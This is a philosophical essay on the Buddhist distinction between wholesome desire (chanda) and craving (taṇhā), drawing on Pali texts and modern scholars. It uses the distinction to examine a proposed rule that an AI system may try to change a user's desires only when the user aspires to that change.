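# Wholesome desire (chanda) and craving (taṇhā) as a basis for consent to having one's desires changed

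## Craving in Buddhist teaching and the proposal to act only on a user's aspiration

Taṇhā and chanda are two words for wanting in Pali, the language of the Theravāda Buddhist scriptures. Taṇhā literally means "thirst", though translators usually render it as "craving", and Buddhists hold it to be the origin of suffering. Chanda can mean any kind of desire, but many Buddhist teachers reserve the word for the wholesome desire to act well, bring about what is good and become free.

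An AI system that talks with someone every day can change what that person wants, and a designer who accepts the Buddhist account of suffering might think it kind to have the system weaken people's cravings. One possible limit is that the system may do so only if the person already wishes to be less driven by craving. Whether this limit is a good one depends on how clearly wholesome desire (chanda) can be distinguished from craving (taṇhā), which depends on what Buddhists mean by craving.

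### The four noble truths

Siddhārtha Gautama, known to Buddhists as the Buddha ("the awakened one"), taught in South Asia in about the fifth century BCE. *Buddhist Data Principles* (Nan Tien Institute, 2026), a submission to a United Nations working group on data governance, describes his teaching as a framework of diagnosis and therapy. The four noble truths, which sum up the teaching, read somewhat like a doctor's findings: an illness, its cause, the existence of a cure, and the treatment.

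The illness is suffering (dukkha), which covers vague dissatisfaction as well as grief and pain. The Buddha's first discourse, according to tradition, lists birth, ageing, illness, death, being stuck with what one dislikes, losing what one likes, and not getting what one wants. The cause is craving, which Bhikkhu Bodhi's translation on the website Buddhadust describes as "seeking delight here and there". The cure is the complete fading away of that craving. Buddhists call this nibbāna (nirvana in Sanskrit) and a person who has reached it an arahant. The treatment is the noble eightfold path: right view, resolve, speech, action, livelihood, effort, mindfulness and concentration. As *From an attention economy to an ecology of attending. A manifesto* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2024) explains, early Buddhists grouped the eight into trainings in wisdom, morality and meditation, and none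 of the eight works properly without the others.

Someone who accepts that craving causes suffering, and who can weaken craving in other people, has a reason to do so.

### From feeling to craving to clinging

Anālayo (2009), in *From Craving to Liberation*, a study of the Pali discourses, tells of a monk who asked the Buddha, "Who craves?" The Buddha rejected the question and said the monk should ask what the condition for craving is. His answer to that question is part of dependent arising, a chain of twelve links. Four of these links, contact, feeling, craving and clinging, explain most of what follows.

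Suppose a phone lights up on a table while its owner is reading a book. The meeting of the eye, the light and the awareness of the light is contact. Contact gives rise to a feeling (vedanā), which in Buddhist usage is the tone of an experience as pleasant, painful or neutral, before any emotion has formed. Here the tone is faintly pleasant, since somebody may have written. The feeling leads to craving, the pull to pick up the phone and have more of that feeling. Clinging (upādāna) is the same pull after it has hardened. The reader checks again ten minutes later with no light to prompt it, and can't imagine the evening without the phone. When the battery dies or nobody writes, the reader suffers.

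In *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, a chapter of his treatise *Buddhadhamma*, the Thai scholar-monk P. A. Payutto writes that craving follows feeling without any thought, though thought can interrupt it. In one of his examples, a listener hears a melodious sound but recognises it as an alarm, which cuts off the craving, and the listener does something else. Anālayo also places the practice at the moment when feelings arise, and its aim is not to stop the feelings themselves. He cites a young Brahmin who watched the Buddha closely for some time and reported that the Buddha tasted his food without any passion for the taste. Presumably, an arahant can likewise find something pleasant without craving it.

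Craving, on this account, has little to do with need. In another of the discourses that Anālayo retells, King Koravya cannot understand why Raṭṭhapāla, who is young, healthy and the son of the wealthiest family in town, has become a monk. Raṭṭhapāla asks what the king would do if he heard of a rich and easily conquered country to the east. The king says he would conquer it, and admits that he would also want countries to the west and beyond the sea. Raṭṭhapāla uses these answers to show him what it means to be a slave to craving. Getting what one craves doesn't end the trouble either. The Buddha's followers memorised a list of nine states rooted in craving, which runs from searching for a thing to gaining it, deciding what to do with it, growing attached to it, hoarding it, and finally "sticks and swords".

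### Three kinds of craving

In the same first discourse, the Buddha divides craving into three kinds. Craving for sense pleasure (kāma-taṇhā) is the most obvious. Its objects can be sights, sounds, smells, tastes and touches, and also thoughts, because Buddhists count the mind as a sixth sense.

Craving for existence (bhava-taṇhā) is craving to be or become something. Payutto glosses it as craving for the importance, stability and immortality of the self. In a related discourse, the Buddha traces 108 forms of craving to the notion "I am", through thoughts such as "should I be otherwise?" and "may I become like this". This craving is also common in small matters. Someone who checks their phone to see whether anyone has admired a photograph is probably driven by it at least as much as by a desire for pleasure.

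Translators disagree about craving for non-existence (vibhava-taṇhā). Peter Harvey's translation on Access to Insight has "craving for extermination (of what is not liked)", which would cover the ordinary wish that an unpleasant thing go away. Others take it as a wish for one's own annihilation. Anālayo accepts suicidal wishes as the obvious example but doubts that they are the only one, since the Buddha names this craving alongside two of the most basic human motives. He points to a discourse in which the Buddha lists seven views about how the self comes to an end. Four of them involve very advanced states of meditation, such as the experience of boundless space. Hardly anyone reaches those states, so the people who held such views must have seen annihilation as something to achieve through practice, perhaps by merging with an ultimate reality. On Anālayo's reading, the craving therefore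 ranges from suicide to mysticism, and all the cases involve the belief in a self to get rid of. The Buddha compared people in this position to a dog running in circles around the pillar it is leashed to.

Both readings fit a workable definition of this as craving to be rid of oneself or of one's condition. This craving will cause difficulties later, because a person who says "I want to be rid of all this wanting" may be expressing it.

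### Wholesome, unwholesome, and the texts

Buddhists distinguish wholesome (kusala) states of mind, which lead away from suffering, from unwholesome (akusala) ones, which lead towards it. The Pali word kusala connotes health and competence as much as virtue. Payutto lists "healthy", "faultless" and "arising from wisdom" among the senses that the old commentators gave it, and some scholars prefer to translate it as "skilful". Whether a state is wholesome doesn't depend on how pleasant or easy it is. In right effort, the sixth part of the path, the practitioner continually applies this distinction, preventing unwholesome states from arising and dropping those that have arisen, while arousing and maintaining wholesome ones.

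Writers on chanda and taṇhā draw on texts of very different ages. The discourses (suttas) are presented as records of what the Buddha and his close disciples taught. Monks and nuns preserved them by recitation, and much of the material probably took shape by the third century BCE, although tradition holds that the canon was first written down in Sri Lanka in the first century BCE. The Abhidhamma, also part of the canon, sorts mental states into systematic lists and definitions. Scholars generally think it is later than most of the discourses and that its composition began around the third century BCE. The commentaries explain the canon line by line, and Buddhaghosa and other scholars compiled many of them around the fifth century CE from older material that is now lost. These dates are uncertain, but roughly nine hundred years separate the Buddha from the commentators. The gap matters here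 because Payutto traces the commentators' reading of chanda as a distinctively wholesome quality to a definition in the Abhidhamma.

### Why "Buddhism teaches the end of desire" misleads

Buddhism teaches that craving (taṇhā) causes suffering and that nibbāna is its end, but Payutto argues that this does not mean giving up every desire. He opens his chapter with two complaints from people who think it does. One is that a country of people without desires could never develop. The other is that Buddhism demands the impossible, because nobody can practise for nibbāna without desiring it. He attributes both complaints to the translation of taṇhā as "desire", which leads people who hear that they should abandon taṇhā to conclude that every desire has to go. Webster, in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon* (2005), likewise calls it an oversimplification to say that Buddhism seeks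 an end of all desire, and complains that many readers miss how many types of wanting the texts distinguish.

The best evidence for their view is that the path itself includes desire. In the standard description of right effort, as Payutto quotes it, the practitioner "generates desire" to abandon unwholesome states and bring about wholesome ones.

The Pali word there is chanda. Elsewhere the Buddha uses it for the desire that causes suffering, so the word alone doesn't show which kind of desire is meant. Payutto adopts the convention of using taṇhā only for unwholesome desire and chanda only for the wish to do good and to bring things to their best condition.

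### The aspiration rule

Buddhist writers on AI have mostly worried that it feeds craving. Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, argues that platforms competing for attention can change people from within through "algorithmically reinforced craving", until no one can tell choice from compulsion. That worry is reasonable, but building Buddhist ethics into AI raises the opposite one.

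*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to "Prioritize alleviating suffering as the foundational criterion for interpreting rules" and to treat every being's suffering as a sign of the model's own misalignment. The prompt concerns how to answer a request and does not tell the model to change anyone's desires. But according to the second noble truth, craving causes suffering, so a capable system that must relieve suffering has a reason to work on the cravings of everyone it talks to. A man who asks for restaurant tips might get answers that, over some months, gently reduce his interest in restaurants. He might even be better off, but he never asked for that change.

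The Nan Tien Institute feels both pulls in one document. It wants governments to turn the algorithms of whole platforms away from craving and reactivity, yet it also holds that genuine mindfulness "cannot be externally imposed but must be internally cultivated". Anyone who believes both things needs some account of when help with craving is welcome. The aspiration rule is one such account:

An AI system may try to change a user's desires only where the user's own aspiration asks for it.

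Aspiration means a person's own wish to become different, in this case to be less driven by craving. The rule is meant to stop a system from judging craving harmful and then reducing it in people who never asked. "Only where" makes the aspiration necessary but leaves open whether it is sufficient. "Try to change" limits the rule to deliberate attempts, since almost any conversation shifts someone's wants a little. "It" ties the permission to a particular change. A woman who tells an assistant that she wants to stop reaching for her phone at night has invited help with that habit, but not with her ambition or her love of food. If her neighbour has the same habit but asks only for a film recommendation, the assistant has no permission to try to change the habit, however bad it looks from outside.

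No published work appears to state the rule in this form. It combines ideas from Buddhist scholarship on desire and research on how AI systems influence what people want, two fields that have had little contact. Bombaerts and colleagues use the contrast between taṇhā and chanda to criticise the attention economy, but not as a test of consent. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender needs information about users' preferences about their own tastes to distinguish welcome changes in those tastes from unwelcome ones. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat "meta-preferences" as limits on how a system may change a person. The closest match is probably a passage in *Positive Alignment*, where Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) distinguish "consented guidance",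 in which users authorise a system to help bring their actions into line with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces the goals. The lack of work combining the two fields isn't very surprising, since Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, observes that Buddhists so far mostly use AI as they find it and have put far less effort into shaping it.

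Buddhist teaching gives a reason to question the wish that is supposed to authorise the change. The woman with the phone may want to be free, or she may be disgusted with herself and want to be rid of the person who keeps reaching for it, and on the Buddhist account only the first wish is wholesome. Even if her wish is wholesome, it is unclear whether wanting to be different amounts to permission for this system to change her by these means, particularly if earlier conversations with the system helped to produce the wish. Acting only on her aspiration also requires someone to distinguish it from a craving that resembles one, but she may not be sure herself, and the assistant has little to go on except what she types.

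## What the word chanda means in the Pali texts

In the Pali canon, taṇhā is nearly always bad, but chanda can be good or bad. T. W. Rhys Davids and William Stede, whose dictionary entry for chanda appears in *The Pāḷi Line*, divided its uses into "as virtue" and "as vice" and found plenty of passages for both. So the woman with the phone couldn't tell whether her wish is wholesome just by calling it chanda.

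Chanda also has a legal sense in the monastic code, where it means the consent that an absent member declares to an official act of the community. The absent monk is agreeing to a community decision by a set procedure, so this usage gives no reason to think that wanting to improve amounts to consenting to be improved.

### Desire as a fault

The first of the five hindrances, mental states that obstruct meditation, is sensual desire, or kāma-chanda in Pali. In a discourse in dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, the Buddha tells his monks to abandon "whatever desire there is for form, whatever lust, delight, craving". Chanda ("desire") comes first in that list and taṇhā ("craving") fourth, with no indication that they differ in kind. Webster also finds chanda, joined to the word for lust, in the chain that leads from craving to arguing and fighting.

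The bluntest statement is the Buddha's conclusion, in a conversation with a headman named Bhadraka, that "Desire is the root of suffering" (dhamma.gift's English text). Bhadraka had asked him to explain how suffering arises and passes away. The Buddha asked whether there was anyone in his town whose execution, imprisonment, fining or censure would grieve him, and whether there was anyone whose misfortune would not. Bhadraka said there were both. In the version in *The Second Noble Truth*, he puts the difference down to "desire & passion", which he feels for some people and not for others. The Buddha then asked about his wife, and Bhadraka replied that he would of course grieve, because his own life would be upset if anything like that happened to her.

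That conclusion uses chanda for desire, with no qualifying word. The headman's example, love for his wife, is also an odd one for a vice. In *Buddhadhamma*, Payutto nonetheless equates this chanda with craving. He cites it alongside a passage in which the Buddha traces the five aggregates subject to clinging to chanda. Buddhists analyse a person into these aggregates, which are the body, feelings, perceptions, volitional formations and consciousness. Payutto reports that the commentators consistently took the chanda in that passage to be taṇhā. This reading is probably right, because otherwise the Buddha would have given suffering two different origins. But it is an inference from doctrine rather than from the word itself.

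### Desire as part of the path

In the standard formula, each of the four tasks of right effort starts with chanda. In *The Book of Analysis*, U Thittila's translation of an Abhidhamma work, the monk "engenders wish, makes effort, arouses energy, exerts the mind, strives". The "wish" is chanda. The monk has to engender it, which suggests that he may not have it yet. A monk who enjoys holding a grudge, for example, must come to want to be rid of it before he can make much effort.

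Chanda is also the first of the four bases of success (iddhipāda), on which a meditator builds concentration. *Desires & Determination on the Path* lists them as desire, persistence, intent and analysis, and tells a story in which Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, offers all four, including desire, as the way to abandon desire. According to BuddhaNet's *The Wings to Awakening*, the first three are also part of the right effort formula. Webster recounts that a practitioner who develops all four is supposed to gain powers such as flying and becoming invisible, which suggests how much early Buddhists thought well-directed desire could do.

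In another discourse the Buddha lists six things that are rare in the world. They include the appearance of a Buddha and sound faculties, and the last is a desire for wholesome qualities. Payutto explains that someone without this desire gets no real benefit from the other five.

Still, as Webster points out, no factor of the eightfold path is called sammā-chanda, or "right desire". This is weak evidence by itself, since right effort includes this desire, but it suggests that nobody in the early tradition had made chanda the official opposite of taṇhā.

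### "All things are rooted in desire"

A short discourse in the Aṅguttara Nikāya, a canonical collection arranged by number, makes it difficult to sort the uses of chanda into two groups. The Buddha tells his monks how to answer ten questions that followers of other sects might ask about all things, beginning with what those things are rooted in. In *Rooted*, Thanissaro Bhikkhu's translation, the first answer is "All phenomena are rooted in desire." The next three are that phenomena come into play through attention, originate in contact and meet in feeling. The remaining answers are concentration, mindfulness, discernment, release, the deathless and nibbāna.

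The Buddha tells the headman that chanda is the root of suffering, but he tells these monks that it is the root of everything, in a list that seems to describe the path to nibbāna. Does he mean the same thing by chanda both times?

The old commentary on a shorter version of the discourse, which has only the first eight questions, survives in Pali and is on the website AI Tipiṭaka Translations. The commentator takes "all things" to be the five aggregates and chanda to be the wish to act (kattukamyatā-chanda). Thanissaro's note in *Rooted* explains the reasoning: people wish to act, their actions create karma, and that is why the aggregates exist. The commentator adds that the first four answers, from desire to feeling, concern only worldly things. Thanissaro disagrees about desire, because the eightfold path counts as transcendent once it matures, and he thinks it is "obviously rooted in a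 skillful form of desire". The opening of the right effort formula strongly supports his view.

Payutto goes further and holds that chanda in this discourse "definitely does not refer to an unwholesome quality". He argues this from context, since the ten answers together describe the practice from its beginning to its goal. Several sub-commentators read it the same way, and paraphrased the line as saying that wholesome qualities are rooted in desire.

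Tan (2010), in *Kiṁ Mūlaka Sutta*, reports that the Sri Lankan monk Katukurunde Ñāṇananda thought the commentators had missed the point by assuming, from words like mindfulness and wisdom, that the whole list was about wholesome states. Ñāṇananda took it to describe a principle behind skilful and unskilful states alike. Tan agrees, and adds that the Buddha elsewhere speaks of wrong mindfulness and wrong concentration, so even those words don't always refer to something good. But Tan also notes that Ñāṇananda quotes only a sub-commentary. The main commentator, who explained the line in terms of the aggregates and the wish to act, had not limited it to wholesome states.

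Ñāṇananda's reading seems more natural, because the list includes contact and feeling, and craving grows out of them. Payutto partly concedes this when he allows that some of the ten factors may be neutral. If chanda here is simply the wanting that sets things going, the two discourses no longer conflict, because wanting can start someone either towards suffering or on the way out of it.

### The commentators' three senses

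Payutto collects three senses of chanda from the commentaries. The first is desire as craving (taṇhā-chanda), which is the sense in the first hindrance. The second is the wish to act (kattukamyatā-chanda), which is neutral in principle, though the commentators mostly use the term with approval. The third is desire for wholesome qualities (kusaladhamma-chanda), which he also describes as a love of truth and goodness. For example, someone might crave a slice of cake, wish to get up and go to the kitchen, and, on finding the cake gone, want to be patient with whoever ate the last slice.

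Payutto acknowledges that no single passage lists all three senses of chanda. The commentaries usually contrast only two, craving and the wish to act, so the threefold scheme is one he put together himself from older material.

The commentators also used chanda in more than one sense. In some passages that Payutto cites, they treat it as weak craving, a mild liking that recurs and grows into lust, then acute greed. On that account, chanda and taṇhā differ only in strength. But in two works, including the Papañcasūdanī (Buddhaghosa's commentary on the Middle Length Discourses), they divide longing (patthanā) into a craving kind, taṇhā-patthanā, and a wholesome kind, chanda-patthanā. One example of the wholesome kind is a monk in training who still longs for "the supreme security from bondage". Here chanda, without any qualifier, names the wholesome kind and is directly opposed to taṇhā, which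 makes this the closest ancient precedent for the modern pair.

### The definition in the Vibhaṅga

Payutto traces the favourable sense of *chanda* to a definition in the Vibhaṅga, an Abhidhamma work that Thittila translated as *The Book of Analysis*. The Vibhaṅga explains the right effort formula phrase by phrase, and it defines the "wish" in "engenders wish" as "wish, act of wishing, desire to do, skilful righteous wish" (*chando chandikatā kattukamyatā kusalo dhammachando*). The first two terms are *chanda* itself and a derivative of it. The third, the wish to act, could be neutral, but the fourth, a desire for what is good, could not, and the definition lists them together as if they were synonyms. The next chapter repeats the definition for the first base of success. Payutto thinks the commentators most likely got their habit of merging the two senses from this definition.

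This definition covers chanda only in the phrase under discussion, not wherever the word occurs. It answers the question "Therein what is wish?", where "therein" means in that phrase. Right effort is directed at wholesome states, so the wish in it could hardly be anything but wholesome.

Webster also reproduces the Vibhaṅga's very long list of terms for greed, which includes craving, wishing, covetousness, "seamstress", "river" and the fish-hook of Māra, the Buddhist tempter, but not chanda. Perhaps the compilers already leaned towards the good sense of the word. But kāma, an extremely common word for sensual desire, is also missing except in compounds, so the omission of chanda may not mean much.

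### A factor in good and bad minds alike

Abhidhamma scholars analysed each moment of consciousness into mental factors, and they also asked which states of mind contain chanda. Webster quotes the *Abhidhammattha Saṅgaha*, a manual he dates to the twelfth century, which lists chanda as one of thirteen ethically variable factors. These factors take on the moral quality of the mind in which they occur. Seven of them are present in every moment of consciousness. Chanda is one of the other six, the "occasionals", which include energy and zest.

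Greed (lobha) is a separate factor in this system and is always unwholesome. Webster cites C. L. A. De Silva, a modern writer on the Abhidhamma, who says chanda "is not greed, but only a desire to do". A burglar picking a lock has both, since he wants to open the door and is greedy for the jewels. A nurse changing a drip may have the same kind of desire to get something done without any greed. Chanda in this sense often accompanies craving and is not its opposite.

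Bhikkhu Bodhi and U Rewata Dhamma, who wrote a modern guide to the manual, say that other factors in the same state of mind determine whether chanda, such as the burglar's, is good or bad. Webster reasonably finds this vague, but he draws the useful conclusion that the object of a desire does not settle whether the desire is wholesome. For example, someone could want to learn meditation mainly to impress people.

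Two other Indian schools classified chanda differently. The Sarvāstivādins, an influential early school, put it among ten factors that occur in every moment of mind, so on their view everyone always has some wish to act. But for the Theravādins, merely seeing a colour involves no chanda. Vasubandhu, who set out the Sarvāstivāda list in his *Abhidharmakośa*, explained the word with the Sanskrit equivalent of kattukamyatā. The later Yogācāra school moved chanda to a group of five factors that arise only with particular kinds of object, in chanda's case something the person wants. The three schools disagree about how often chanda occurs, but all hold that it can belong to a good mind or a bad one.

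### Payutto's two words and their rivals

Payutto knows that chanda covers all forms of human desire, and his reasons for reserving the word for the wholesome kind are mostly practical. Students of Buddhism already know taṇhā as a bad thing, so taṇhā can cover the unwholesome uses of chanda. Chanda can then serve as shorthand for kusaladhamma-chanda. He also includes the wish to act under chanda, because although it is neutral, the texts mostly use it in a good sense. He adds that his usage "accords with an identical distinction made in the commentaries and later texts". That is true of the two kinds of longing, but rather less true of the passages where chanda is a mild form of craving.

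This convention is good for teaching, but it has no name for the burglar's wish to get the door open. The wish isn't chanda in Payutto's sense, because nothing about it is wholesome, and calling it taṇhā loses the difference between greed and the wish to act. Much of what people ask an AI assistant for, such as a train time or a shorter email, probably involves little more than a wish to get something done, so two words that both imply a moral judgment fit such requests badly.

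Webster surveyed the words for desire hoping to find a consistent Buddhist typology, but decided that the canon doesn't contain one because the words overlap too much. In one discourse the Buddha says that wanting (icchā) binds the world. Āsā, a wish or hope, is in the Vibhaṅga's list for greed, but a spirit named Janavasabha uses it to tell the Buddha that he wishes to become a once-returner, someone who will be reborn in this world only once more. Paṇidhi, which can mean aspiration or resolve, is also in the list for greed, but the Buddha's disciple Sāriputta counts a well-formed resolve among four things that are "very helpful". Even kāma has a harmless use in sotukāma, "wanting to hear".

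In *On the Will in Buddhism* (1898), Caroline Rhys Davids objected to how translators had used the word "desire". She counted seventeen Pali words that leading scholars had translated that way, though every one of them referred to something perverted or excessive. Max Müller had used "desires" for four different terms. Critics who could not read Pali then concluded that Buddhists aimed to suppress the will altogether. Rhys Davids wanted translators to keep "desire" as a morally neutral psychological term and find more specific words for the harmful kinds. She cited as part of her evidence a discourse in which the Buddha describes conversion as a sequence that starts with trust, continues through hearing the teaching and inquiring into it, and leads to desire (chanda), zeal and struggle.

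She believed that the Pali authors did much the same, adding a qualifier whenever they wanted to condemn a desire. The one near-exception she knew of was a legal usage in which chanda alone means partiality in a judge. The headman's discourse is a more serious exception, because the Buddha concludes there that chanda, without any qualifier, is to blame for suffering. Even so, her neutral sense of "desire" is closer to the canon's usage than Payutto's wholesome sense. But it is less useful to a teacher, who has to tell people which of their desires to encourage.

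The Pali canon distinguishes wanting that causes suffering from wanting that the path requires, but the Buddha uses chanda for both. The Vibhaṅga gives the word a good sense in two particular contexts, and the commentators extended that sense while keeping the bad one. The fixed rule that taṇhā is always bad and chanda always good is modern, and Payutto presents it as a convention. So even if we call the woman's wish to put down her phone chanda, we still have to explain what makes it wholesome.

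## How Buddhist writers tell wholesome desire from craving

Calling wholesome desire chanda and craving taṇhā, as Payutto does, is useful only if people can tell the two apart. Much of his chapter in *Buddhadhamma* explains how. He contrasts them by where they come from, what they aim at, how far they involve a sense of self, and how they affect the mind. The closest he comes to a single test is the rule that people are acting from craving if they are seeking pleasant sensations, or trying to protect, promote or undermine a fixed sense of self. The four contrasts show what this rule means in practice, but applying them to the same desire can give different answers.

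### Reflection or reaction

Payutto describes craving as a reaction to feeling in someone who doesn't understand the situation well. Wholesome desire (chanda), in his account, starts with wise reflection (yoniso manasikāra), which is careful attention to causes and consequences. The commentators named wise reflection as the cause of chanda. Payutto finds the same order in two discourses where the Buddha describes how a student learns. The student hears a teaching, memorises it, examines what it means and comes to understand it. Chanda arises only after the student understands, and perseverance follows.

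Payutto also imagines two boys, named Craving and Chanda, who hear a radio for the first time. Both enjoy the sound, and they differ only in how they respond to that pleasure. Craving thinks about how popular a radio would make him, pesters his parents for one and considers stealing it from a shop if they refuse. Chanda wonders how the machine makes the sounds and what people could use it for. He finds a technician to question and may want to build a radio himself.

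Payutto thinks that reflection moves people only by showing them the value of a thing, after which their minds incline towards it without force or enticement. This seems rather optimistic, since many people understand why they should floss and still don't. He would probably answer that they are avoiding a small discomfort, because he believes that craving leads people to put things off more often than to act.

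### The janitor's salary and the trip to the cinema

The second contrast concerns what a person wants from an action. Payutto gives the example of Mr. Gully, a janitor who earns $300 a month. He argues that cleaning results in a clean building, while the salary results from an agreement between people, although most people would say that Mr. Gully gets the salary because he cleans. Payutto points out that some people clean buildings for nothing and most people who draw a salary never clean one. In a second example, a father promises to take his daughter to the cinema if she finishes a book. The direct result of reading is knowledge, while the trip results from her father's promise.

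If Mr. Gully has only craving, he wants the money and doesn't care about the building. Chanda would make him want the building to be clean, and so want to clean it. Payutto says that craving leads to "seeking" and chanda leads to action. Someone with only craving may take an easier way to the reward if there is one. Mr. Gully may sweep half-heartedly, or steal. The girl may read the first, middle and last pages and say she has finished, or take money from her mother and go to the cinema alone. The employer then needs a supervisor and the father has to question his daughter about the plot, which gives Mr. Gully and the girl new rules to get around.

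Payutto describes well what goes wrong when people work only for rewards, but his argument about causes is weaker. An agreement can cause things too, and the salary may well arrive more reliably than the knowledge, since the girl in his example can read distractedly and learn nothing. It is also unclear what he would say if the janitor, Mr. Gully, had no interest in floors but wanted the $300 to feed his children. His remarks on food suggest an answer. He says that someone who reflects on why the body needs food can treat looking for it by honest means as a responsibility, and that even monks have to look for it. So Mr. Gully's wish for money might be wholesome if he wants it for his children's health, and we can't judge the wish without considering what the money is for.

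The contrast also counts some bad desires as chanda. Suppose a burglar loves picking locks and would do it for no reward. He wants the direct result of his action, which is an open door, and he takes great care over it. Payutto would surely not call this chanda, because opening other people's doors isn't good. So wanting the direct result of an action doesn't make a desire wholesome, and we need some other way to decide which results are good.

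### Health, admiration and medicine

The third contrast is that craving involves a sense of self, which wholesome desire does not need. According to Payutto, when people feel pleasure and want more of it, they also come to see themselves as the owner or consumer of whatever gives it, and start to see other people as rivals. With wholesome desire, someone travelling in the countryside may see an enormous tree, delight in it and hope that it comes to no harm, despite having nothing to gain from it. People can have the same attitude to their own bodies if they simply want their organs to work well.

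He applies this to a person who resolves to eat moderately to become strong, attractive and healthy, and separates the thought into three parts. Recognising that a healthy body is the proper result of eating is understanding. Being content with the prospect of good health is chanda. Wanting the health to be "mine", wanting others to notice it, and hoping to be prettier or stronger than somebody else are craving.

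Payutto answers the objection that people want good health only so that they can enjoy themselves more. He says that health is good in itself and that what people do with it is a separate step, since they might use it to do kind deeds or practise meditation. His reply shows that people can want health for good reasons, but not that they usually do. In his examples, health is also a means to something else, just as sweeping was a means to a salary. So wanting one thing for the sake of another can't be what makes a desire craving.

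The medicine case shows the fourth contrast, the effect on the mind. Payutto holds that someone with chanda is calm, concentrated and willing to make an effort, while someone with craving is restless and looks for ways to avoid the work. A sick person gets no pleasure from medicine, so craving for pleasure gives no reason to take it, but reflecting on what the medicine does can motivate them. Some patients can't do this, and a friend has to frighten them with the thought of death until they take the medicine in a panic. Payutto classes the panic as craving for existence, because the patient's mind is clouded and agitated.

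The criteria conflict in the case of the frightened patient. He wants to recover, which is what medicine is for, and he takes the medicine instead of avoiding it. His desire seems wholesome if we look only at the result he wants, but it is craving if we look at its origin, its concern with self-preservation, or his state of mind. Conversely, someone who plans revenge over several years may be calm, focused and hard-working, and may have thought carefully about the consequences. Payutto would presumably still count this desire as craving because the plan serves the person's sense of self. Agitation is therefore at best a common symptom of craving, and calm doesn't guarantee that a desire is wholesome.

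### Kindness and possessive love

Buddhists call the wish for other beings to be well and happy mettā, or lovingkindness. The commentators call lust its near enemy because people easily mistake lust for lovingkindness, and they call ill will, which nobody would mistake for it, the distant enemy. Payutto treats mettā as the form chanda takes towards living beings, and selfish love (sineha) as another name for craving.

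Payutto suggests telling wholesome desire from craving in love by asking oneself: if I could no longer get pleasure or security from this person, would I still love them and be glad that they were well? A husband whose love fades as his wife's looks change had at least a good deal of craving. Payutto thinks parents usually do better, since they tend to go on loving a child everyone else has abandoned. But they may want the child to have high social standing so they can share in the prestige, and they tend to take the child's side in quarrels without looking at the facts.

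This question is probably the most useful of his criteria, because it asks what the love depends on. A man can greatly enjoy his wife's company and still pass. It also helps explain the Buddha's conversation with Bhadraka, the headman who said he would grieve for his wife because his own life would be upset. His reason was about himself, which may be why the Buddha could use love for a wife as an example of the desire that causes suffering. But to answer the question honestly, people have to predict how they would feel in a situation they have never been in, and they may flatter themselves.

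A similar question works for good deeds done for status. Payutto accepts that people can crave good things, such as being a hero, being reborn as a god, or being thought a good person, and he usually attributes this to craving for existence. A donor who pays for a hospital wing to see her name on it has done something good, and the patients are no worse off for her motive. She could ask whether she would still have paid if nobody ever found out.

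### Wanting the same thing in different ways

Webster says that the object of a desire doesn't settle whether the desire is wholesome. He gives the example of two people who want the same drug, one to relieve acute pain and the other for recreation. He adds that motives don't fully settle this either, because a person can want something calmly or in a grasping way. In another of his examples, someone may wish to understand a Buddhist teaching, or may grasp at understanding and become so attached to the belief "I have understood" that they stop learning.

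Webster also thinks the difference between wholesome and unwholesome is partly one of degree. Throwing a pen across the room in frustration is unwholesome, he says, but less so than kicking the cat. Classifying every desire as either chanda or taṇhā makes such differences easy to miss. The hospital donor may care a little about the plaque and a lot about the patients, so her desire may be mostly wholesome.

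### How the two desires feed each other

Payutto thinks that in people who are not yet awakened, craving and chanda constantly alternate, and each can give rise to the other. For example, someone may be absorbed in work they enjoy, then start to think of it as "my work" and wonder how it compares with other people's. If praise comes, they want more of it, and years later they may miss being praised.

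In that example, something good leads to something bad, and Payutto thinks well-meaning people are particularly prone to this. A person who wants a clean and orderly monastery may start to resent that another is cleaner. A teacher who has done everything possible for a pupil may become bitter when the pupil doesn't improve. In the worst case, a reformer who longs for a virtuous society may turn to violence against people who won't cooperate.

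Craving can also lead to wholesome desire. Payutto describes a student who chooses medicine because doctors are rich. If money is all he wants, he may learn just enough to qualify, or drop out. If he also wants people to respect him as a doctor, he has a reason to study hard, since respected doctors know a lot. As he studies, he may come to love medicine for its own sake, but he may still look for the post with the highest salary and the most prestige. A second student chooses medicine because she has seen people fall ill and wants to help them. If she keeps that attitude, she will probably look for the post where she can do the most good.

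Payutto sometimes says that the two desires overlap, but in the cases he describes in detail, one usually follows the other. This fits the Abhidhamma scholars' practice of analysing the mind moment by moment. During an hour of sweeping, Mr. Gully could take pride in a clean corridor at some moments and think about payday at others. One act can therefore have both motives, even if no single moment does. It makes sense to ask which desire predominates in the act as a whole.

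This also explains why Payutto doesn't condemn the father who offers the trip to the cinema. The offer appeals to craving, but it may get the girl reading long enough to discover that she likes it. If she never does, Payutto counts the exercise as a failure, and he warns that children raised on such rewards may grow up unwilling to do anything good without a reward. He therefore wants parents to plan carefully and help the child throughout, preferably by explaining why reading is worthwhile.

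### Judging desires by their results

Ṭhānissaro (2023), who translated *Rooted*, argues in *Desires*, a study guide to the discourses, that everyone wants to be happy and that every other desire is a strategy for becoming so. A person feels that something is missing, imagines what would put it right, and tries to get it. The desire is skilful (his translation of kusala) if the solution leads to happiness, and unskilful if it doesn't. A desire can fail because it aims at something impossible, such as never growing old. It can require lying or cheating, which spoils the result. Or the person can get what they wanted, like a climber who reaches the summit of Everest but then has to come down, and find that it doesn't keep them happy.

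The method is a kind of supervised trial and error. *Beyond Desire & Passion* (Ṭhānissaro, 2025) retells the Buddha's instructions to his young son Rāhula. Before acting, Rāhula should ask whether what he wants to do would harm himself or anyone else. He should ask again while acting, stopping if he sees harm, and once more afterwards. If something he said or did turned out to be harmful, he should admit it to a more experienced practitioner and try not to repeat it. If he finds no harm, he should take joy in that and continue training. Rāhula will still make mistakes, but he can learn from them if he acted on what he thought was a good intention.

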